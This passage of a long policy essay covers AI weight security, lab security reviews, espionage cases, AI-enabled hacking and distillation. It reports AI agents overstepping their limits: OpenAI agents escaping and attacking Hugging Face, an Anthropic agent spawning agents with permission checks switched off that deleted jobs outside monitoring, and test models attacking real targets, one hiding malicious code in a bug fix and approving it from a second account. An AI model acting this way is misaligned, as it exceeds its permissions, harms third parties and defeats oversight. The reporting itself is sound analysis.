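Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, also reject nonproliferation, but their argument doesn't depend on a theory of slow adoption. The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) replied in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI differs from nuclear technology in its range of uses, how easily states can control its ingredients, and how it confers power.

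Nuclear technology has one dominant geopolitical use, the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Governments could therefore treat the whole field with suspicion without crippling their economies. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and even armies will mostly use it for purposes other than weapons, such as helping officers make decisions.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its ingredients. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. One American company, Nvidia, designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company dominates their manufacture, using machines from a single Dutch firm. But smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips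 to China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay the spread of a technology but can't prevent it.

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and having even an old, crude one changes how every other country treats it. An old AI model has no such effect, because the power a country gets from AI rises with the AI's performance, as with aircraft carriers or engines. A country that is somewhat behind in AI therefore gets somewhat less power from it.

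The argument about chips has held up only in part. On Kahl's later figures, the American lead in computing power is still a real barrier to a rival state, but not to a gang that needs only one server. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

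The ease of copying AI also makes each theft more damaging, a consequence that Horowitz and Kahn don't draw. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. The lack of a scarce ingredient makes it harder to stop a country from building its own AI, which is a good reason to doubt that an IAEA for AI would work, but it is also a reason to protect model weights better.

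Their point about power also leads to a moderate conclusion. If AI's value is continuous, a lead is worth protecting roughly in proportion to its length, and a short lead wouldn't justify turning an industry into a weapons programme. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Aschenbrenner's whole case rests on that possibility, and comparing AI with uranium can't settle whether he is right.

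### The hacking ability of the 2026 models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of security flaws across every major operating system and browser. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) called it both an audit that defenders had already failed and a warning of attacks to come. *Anthropic Mythos* (Blank, 2026) concluded that it shifts the advantage towards attackers.

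In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed the normal-technology view, wrote that better tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless the balance between attackers and defenders changed. Then hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that it was now plausible that such agents would upset the balance. They weren't certain, but they thought the evidence was strong enough to call for urgent action. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

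They also wrote that cyberattack has unusual properties that let agents carry it out autonomously, which weakens their own comparison with fuzzers. A fuzzer produces a list of crashes, and an expert still has to turn one of them into a break-in. An agent can do that part too, so many more people can use it to attack.

History doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders will gain. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars have argued for decades about whether cyberspace favours attackers, and they lean towards thinking it does. Yet the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* observes that the global catastrophes so often predicted have never happened. Both can be true if many individual attacks succeed but society absorbs the losses.

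The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988. The worm, a student's experiment, infected a tenth of the machines on the internet and prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. Building resilience by learning from accidents depends on the early ones being small.

The theory's claim that organisations adopt technology slowly creates a harder problem for it, because defenders are organisations too. A hospital that takes years to make use of AI will also take years to make use of AI-assisted defence, while its attackers face no such delay. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that the ability to attack may spread faster than anyone can distribute defences to everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about electrified factories therefore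 counts against relying on resilience alone. Slow adopters need more time to prepare their defences, and giving them time is the one thing Narayanan and Kapoor agree restrictions can do.

By November 2026 their emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and described AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities they expect to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They concede much of what Thompson and Aschenbrenner say about the technology itself. But Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. Because they still expect highly capable models to be widely available,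 they continue to look beyond nonproliferation for protection. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become the central one.

Apart from hacking, the strongest criticism concerns biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on an internet forum, objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and reveals little about the technology. It gives engineered disease as the most concrete route to catastrophe, because AI need only lower the skill required to make a pathogen and doesn't have to act on its own. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now also treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible possibility.

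Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker must still buy materials, find equipment and learn laboratory skills that nobody can pick up from text, and that society can add checks at each step. The practical question is then how good those checks can become before AI gives attackers enough help to get past them. Even the forum critic grants that the conclusions about resilience can hold without the claim that AI is a normal technology.

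### Does the view excuse weak security?

Treating AI as a normal technology does not justify a company guarding its weights badly. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments deciding who may have powerful AI, but a company that secures its own servers takes away nobody's freedom. They list the theft of a closed model's weights among the shocks that society should prepare for and recommend ordinary security principles, such as giving each person only the access their job requires.

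Kapoor and Narayanan's later writing points towards more security. In September, they agreed with the security professionals who said that OpenAI had failed to take adequate precautions with its agents, and admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Their argument concerns agents that escape by themselves, but it is hard to see why a company should be liable for an agent that escapes and not for a model that it lets someone steal.

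Their account of earlier industries supports the same conclusion. Steamboat owners and meatpackers neglected safety as long as the harm fell on other people, and regulation then made them responsible for it. The theft of model weights would also mostly harm people outside the company, so a legal minimum of security, which is close to what Heiding and Inglis want, would be a normal remedy.

The view does lower the value of the most expensive protection. If an equally capable open model will appear within a few months, preventing a theft delays misuse by only those few months. That delay might easily justify measures at about SL3, which stop criminals and disaffected employees. It does little to justify measures at SL5, which take years to build and would slow everyone who works under them, unless open models fall further behind or the stolen model is unusually dangerous.

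Even a few months' head start over attackers can matter a good deal. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. This form of resilience also depends on the company keeping its weights secure, because a thief who stole them in the first week could have searched for the same flaws before defenders had fixed them.

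So both camps have reason to want AI companies to protect their models well, and both have criticised the companies for neglecting basic precautions. They could also agree on a legal minimum for security, and perhaps on modest controls on chips. They disagree mainly about how much power the state should have over people and ideas, such as requiring clearances for researchers and limiting what they may publish.

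## How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their models

Anthropic has published far more about its security than OpenAI has, so most of what outsiders know about current practice comes from Anthropic's own documents. Much of the rest comes from the Financial Times, which reported in December 2026 on outside security reviews of both companies.

### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises stronger protections as its models become more dangerous. The policy groups these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a separate scale from RAND's despite the similar name. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it upgraded its protections to the third level, ASL-3, as a precaution. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, though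 it hadn't established that the model needed this much protection.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Staff computers run only approved programs. Changes to the code that protects the weights may need extra reviewers, though Claude helps to check the routine ones. The company also sets up honeypots, decoy systems that only an intruder has reason to touch. Its October 2024 plans included fake model weights as bait and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices (Anthropic, 2026).

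Anthropic says most of these controls are ordinary good practice at security-conscious companies. It describes one as experimental, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit in place in May 2025 was preliminary, and Anthropic expected to lower it over time until a thief would struggle to copy out the weights unnoticed, which implies that it wasn't yet that low. The company said it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related work, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range its policy had anticipated.

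The standard covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. It leaves out state programmes that single out Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable skills and backing.

Anthropic left them out because it thought the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous, and it expected further testing to confirm this. That reasoning makes sense for biological weapons, since a state that wants one can employ its own biologists. But it is weak for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds thousands of security flaws and would help even a state that already has good hackers.

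The standard also leaves out "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Among employees, the standard therefore covers only those who would have to break in to reach the weights. An earlier version of the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4.

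RAND's SL3 should stop a single employee with access, so Anthropic's third level is less demanding than RAND's on this point. The rule requiring a second person's approval must still hinder an employee acting alone, but Anthropic didn't claim that it would be enough to stop one.

### What Anthropic conceded in August 2026

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026. According to a security blogger's guide to it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's standard for protecting weights still doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new chains of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't stop such attackers, and said that no other frontier developer could either. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that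 Anthropic said its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Opus 4.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it didn't need to stop these attackers, but its justification in 2026 was that nobody could. The second position is more candid and more worrying, because Anthropic now accepts that a state would find the models worth the effort of stealing.

The appendix lists ten controls, most of them already known in 2025. The new ones include requiring people with powerful cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour and blocking sensitive operations from unapproved locations on the network. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't show which controls they apply to. The redaction makes sense because a public list of gaps would help a thief, but readers can't tell whether, for instance, the requirement for a second person's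 approval has exceptions.

Anthropic also expects its models to become harder to protect. It rents computing power from a growing number of providers, some more secure than others, and it expects attackers' abilities to grow faster than its defences. As the company checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. If the American companies do block distillation, they may prompt the theft campaign that Aschenbrenner predicted.

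The blogger's guide also describes an accident that fits none of the standard's categories of attacker. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company's monitoring didn't cover these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. A thief who took over an agent like that would have had an insider's access without recruiting anyone.

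A control can also fail without anyone noticing. For eleven months, Anthropic's outside contractors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log that would have recorded what they missed. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters guard against misuse rather than theft, but the lapse shows that a list of ten security controls is not proof that all ten are running.

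An outside reviewer might have caught some of this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the report but didn't, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi also credits the company with disclosing a good deal that it could have kept private.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't reach that level itself, which isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company that pays for SL4 when its competitors don't may fall behind them. But the recommendation won't protect any models until a government or an agreement among the companies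 makes it binding.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks several kinds of dangerous ability and rates models as High or Critical in each. Models that have reached the Critical level, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, "require additional safeguards (safety and security controls) during development", as quoted in the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This applies whether or not OpenAI releases them. Such promises about unreleased models seem to be rare, but they matter because a company's best model may spend months on its own servers before anyone outside sees it.

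The essay finds the details vague or missing, including what the extra security would be and when it would start. It also identifies a loophole in the rule. Companies keep many internal variants of their models, such as copies without trained refusals, which they need for safety tests. A small variant like this may never go through the evaluation that would rate it Critical, even though a thief might prefer it to the public version. The essay recommends that companies list all their internal models and give the riskier ones stronger protection by default.

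OpenAI rates two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for hacking, so its own framework now requires additional security for both. The company has published little that would let an outsider judge what it added.

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research than for models that could help with weapons or hacking. These recommendations were for the whole field and don't show what level Google's own systems have reached.

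### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't confirm the report independently. It is also a little unclear who did the reviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says only that RAND wrote the standards that the reviewers applied. The evidence that RAND also did the reviews is Anthropic's complaint, reported by Faisal, that RAND did them without access to the company's internal systems.

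Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that the companies' security was "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor". She said she and others had warned about this for years. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the amount the companies spend on protecting their models did not match how dangerous they say the models are.

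Anthropic's complaint affects what the reviews can prove. A reviewer outside a company can read its policies, examine the systems it exposes to the internet and talk to people who have worked there. That may be enough to show that the company falls short of a security level, since it only has to miss one requirement. But it can't show that the company has reached a level, because the reviewer would have to confirm that every control works and that nobody has quietly exempted a team from it. In a rating of "at or just below SL3", "below" is therefore easier to support from outside than "at". If the reviewers' lack of access misled them, they may well have been too generous.

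Anthropic's documents support the less flattering reading. Its standard excluded employees with access to the weights, whom RAND's third level includes. The company also didn't dispute the larger point that it can't reliably stop a state, which it had already acknowledged in August.

A single rating also hides the fact that a company can have some SL4 measures and lack some SL3 ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's list of approved programs is a measure RAND places at SL4. The company's limits on outgoing data are also a step towards SL4, but the network enforces them, and RAND requires hardware to do so at that level. EconoTimes points out that the rating describes the companies and not any particular model, so it can't show whether they guard their best models better than the rest.

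A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had inside access to part of Anthropic's defences and spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Reading policies would probably not have revealed the weaknesses. But if a tester with full access finds nothing, that shows only that one skilled person failed in a few weeks. An SL4 attacker has a hundred specialists and a year, which no review can fully reproduce.

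### Guarding the offices and the staff

Both companies have also started to guard against spies who might apply for jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. A retired head of the NSA sits on its board. OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it keeps its private meeting rooms apart from the public ones. At Meta, which also builds large models, even senior vice-presidents need advance permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

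Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says it vets its personnel strictly and monitors them for signs of insider risk. In the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, it said that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure its employees.

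These measures offer some protection against the insiders whom the 2025 standard left out. They resemble a state's compartments and clearances, but the companies lack a government's powers of investigation, and hiring former intelligence officers doesn't provide them. The hires show that the companies take the threat seriously, but not how many spies the new teams would catch.

Physical barriers such as turnstiles probably protect research ideas more than model weights. They help against eavesdroppers, but a thief who wants the weights will mostly try to get in over the network.

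Anthropic has also given up some time for security. In November it decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision. EconoTimes reports that the company must also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for its own research. During that wait, fewer people and systems should need access to a model whose behaviour the company hardly knows yet. Six weeks is long enough to close known gaps, such as teams with exemptions from a control, but not to design new hardware or rebuild a data centre. The six-week delay can therefore bring Anthropic closer to a solid SL3 but hardly to SL4.

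### When AI supplies the skill

A solid SL3 may also protect a company less than it did when RAND defined the levels in 2024. The level is meant to stop ten experienced professionals with up to a million dollars. This made sense as a line between criminals and states because skilled hackers were scarce, and a gang couldn't easily assemble a hundred of them. If a model can do a specialist's work for a few dollars, ten professionals can do what used to take many more, and defences that once earned SL3 will no longer stop a team of that size.

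In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes attackers it caught using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and writes that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A group it links to Russian espionage used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective went from one developer's stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Chinese undergraduates ran Claude around the clock on the software inside network equipment, and one of their set-ups produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

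The undergraduates' result is relevant to Anthropic's standard, which treats attacks through new zero-days as something only states and about ten exceptional groups can carry out. A possible zero-day still falls far short of a working chain of them. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show what the average criminal can do. But none of the hacking cases involved the company's strongest models.

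In a June 2026 analysis of 832 accounts, Anthropic questioned whether technical sophistication was still a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is. The technology blog Virtual Uncle reports that the least skilled attackers in the analysis used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The real gap may be larger, because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, which would leave some of the best attackers out of the sample.

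On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It had tested whether the two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network, which it had hardened without planting any way to break in. Both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April.

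On RAND's scale, the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could pay for five runs at $168 each. The SL3 attacker's million dollars would pay for almost 6,000. This comparison is too pessimistic, though, because the test made things easier for the models. No defenders were watching the network or responding to the attack. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse.

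The danger is limited for now because an amateur with $168 can't simply buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. An attacker would have to get around the public version's safeguards, wait for an equally capable open model, or steal the weights. Anyone who stole one company's weights would also have an excellent tool for breaking into the others.

The lack of defenders in the institute's test matters more for AI companies than it would for a hospital, because OpenAI and Anthropic employ good security staff and have the best models before anybody else does. They can use those models to look for flaws in their own systems and to watch for intruders at all hours. How much this helps is uncertain, because the test measured only attack. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an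 open letter in August warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. These companies sell AI and security products, but they would hardly have signed it if they thought defenders were comfortably ahead.

States have advantages over gangs besides skill. A state can bribe or threaten an engineer's family, tamper with equipment before delivery, or order a company on its own territory to cooperate. AI doesn't give criminals much of that power. SL4 and SL5 will therefore still describe attacks that criminals can't carry out, even if the technical part of an SL4 attack becomes easy.

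AI also weakens some defences more than others. Software that recognises known malware loses most of its value against agents that rewrite the malware until it passes. Requiring a second person's approval holds up better, but only if the approver really is a second person. In July 2026 the UK institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with models that had internet access, and in ten of the runs the models took unauthorised action against real targets. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then approved the change from another account it controlled. Anthropic requires a physical key, which makes this trick harder because an attacker would need two employees' keys as well as their accounts.

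A cap on outgoing data is the defence that depends least on the attacker's skill, because even a skilled attacker can't make a terabyte much smaller. But Anthropic's cap is enforced by the network, so an intruder who has taken over the network may be able to raise it. Raising a cap built into hardware would require going to the data centre. For this reason, the lack of a hardware cap, which seemed minor in 2024, has become one of the more important gaps in Anthropic's defences.

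## What has been stolen, leaked or copied so far

The public record contains two leaks of model weights, several cases in which someone took research or tried to, and a great deal of copying done just by asking a model questions. By early December 2026 no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a closed frontier model.

### Two leaks of weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It planned to give the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to download them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta could not get them back. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish credit the leak with starting a wave of work on open models. They also mention a suspicion that the leak was deliberate, so that Meta could release a model without taking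 responsibility for it.

The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Within days, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The copy was watermarked, so Mistral could probably tell which customer it came from, but by then anyone could download it.

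In both cases the company had already given the file to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. Neither model was at the frontier. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, and Mistral had built its model on one that Meta gave away.

The leaks still expose a problem for companies that want outsiders to test their models. A company can let auditors send questions without giving them the weights, but Volkov and colleagues think such audits are shallow because the auditor can't look inside the model to see why it behaves as it does. They would rather give auditors access to the weights in a SCIF or on a laptop with no working ports. They don't know whether this would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten.

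### Research and trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted the material into the notes program on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, and Google's monitoring did not detect it. Within a year he had taken more than two thousand pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. During that time a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded his own AI company in Shanghai. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he would seem to be at work while he was in China.

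Google questioned him in early December 2023 about a more recent upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. It found the earlier copying only at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his company. About 19 months had passed since the first upload. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, but not that the government had sent him.

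In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole research details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems that hold the models. Executives told staff that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The only public account of the hacker's identity comes from the company. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to its board after the break-in that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese spies.

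On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a file in an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that let anyone reconstruct the tool's source code, about half a million lines. People noticed within hours and made copies. The file contained no model weights, but it showed competitors how Anthropic turns a model into an agent.

In the best-documented spying case, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had planted it two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

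A listening device was found in an OpenAI conference room that had no camera, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere had filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about six times in September, though he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him going in and looking behind the television. He had also used an office tool to look up meeting rooms and their calendars, and he left a bag containing a second recorder in another room before his arrest on 9 October.

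The hidden device went unnoticed for only two days, but the engineer may have been collecting information before then. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors later accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The company said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It did not mention research notes or strategy papers, which he may have wanted, given the room where the recorder was hidden.

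The link to a state is still an allegation. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, he was in touch with the Saudi royal family and a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly home. No court has convicted him, and the charge announced in October was intercepting conversations, not espionage. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge had released him on a $1 million bond and that by 3 December prosecutors were asking the court to jail him again. If prosecutors are right about the Saudi connection, the states worth guarding against include some of America's partners.

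Two more cases became public in November 2026. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, admitted an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre firm, whom press reports describe as an alleged Chinese spy. Nvidia's board is examining whether the affair compromised any secrets, according to *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026). *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's top lawyer called a senior Commerce Department official in the late summer of 2025 about the Megaspeed executive's detention in Singapore. Afterwards the department's investigators reportedly had to send their requests to Nvidia through that official. There is no public evidence that Nvidia lost anything. But an American official with a clearance must report a close relationship with a foreigner, and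 a company has no comparable power over its own chief executive. In the other case, which Constantin mentions, a Russian was charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a software company that works for the US military.

### How distillation works

Distillation began as an ordinary engineering technique, and AI companies still use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the classic method, a small "student" model learns to reproduce all the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns. If the teacher gives "closed" 60 per cent and "open" 30 per cent after the words "The bridge is", the student learns to give them the same probabilities.

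Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it outputs, not the probabilities it assigned to other words, so outsiders have to copy it by a cruder method. They write many questions, send them to the model, discard the bad answers and train another model to produce the good ones.

Even this crude form of copying works well. In March 2023 a team at Stanford University bought 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train the smallest LLaMA for less than $100. Their model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as the OpenAI model did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its own R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead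 trained it by trial and reward, without R1's examples.

Someone who copies a model by training another on its answers still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it, and some idea of what to ask. The copy learns mostly what those questions elicit. It may not learn to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who wants a useful model has little reason to collect refusals as training data.

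### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which gives a developer an automatic source of rewards for training. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

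In September the US government added three more companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that the copying is the core of the six firms' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

| Company | Period | American models it copied from | What it wanted, according to the agencies |
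|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 or earlier | Mainly Claude, GPT and Gemini | Programming and mathematics; data for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Programming, customer service, and image and character creation for its models |
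| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and programming for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Programming and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens (word fragments) of output |

The companies reached the models by several routes. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They went through cloud providers and through resellers whose systems strip out details that identify users. They used "transfer stations", a grey market of go-betweens that hide where a request comes from. If an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

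The advisory is good evidence that the copying happened but weaker evidence that the companies depended on it, because it doesn't estimate how good any of these models would have been without the copied data. DeepSeek, the company the agencies discuss at greatest length, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic reported, though the agencies may well have seen much more traffic than Anthropic could.

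Some of the advisory's details are also odd. It says that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the first two came out in August 2025 and the third at the end of September, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the V3 name until December 2025, so the agencies may have treated several campaigns as one. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to use. These slips don't undermine the main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on any single detail in the advisory.

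### Why a vault doesn't help

None of this copying involved access to the weights. A company could keep the weights on an air-gapped machine in a guarded bunker, and customers could still train another model on the answers it sells. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. If an exchange averages a thousand words, or about six kilobytes, then all 16 million come to roughly 100 gigabytes. That data left as normal answers to customers, and it is a tenth of the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

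A limit on outgoing data works well against someone copying the weights file, but it can't stop customers from copying a model through its answers unless the company also stops serving its customers. The company therefore has to work out which customers are copying. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, sharing information with other companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. If the company suspects the wrong customer, altering the answers means selling that customer a worse product without telling them.

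### Is it theft?

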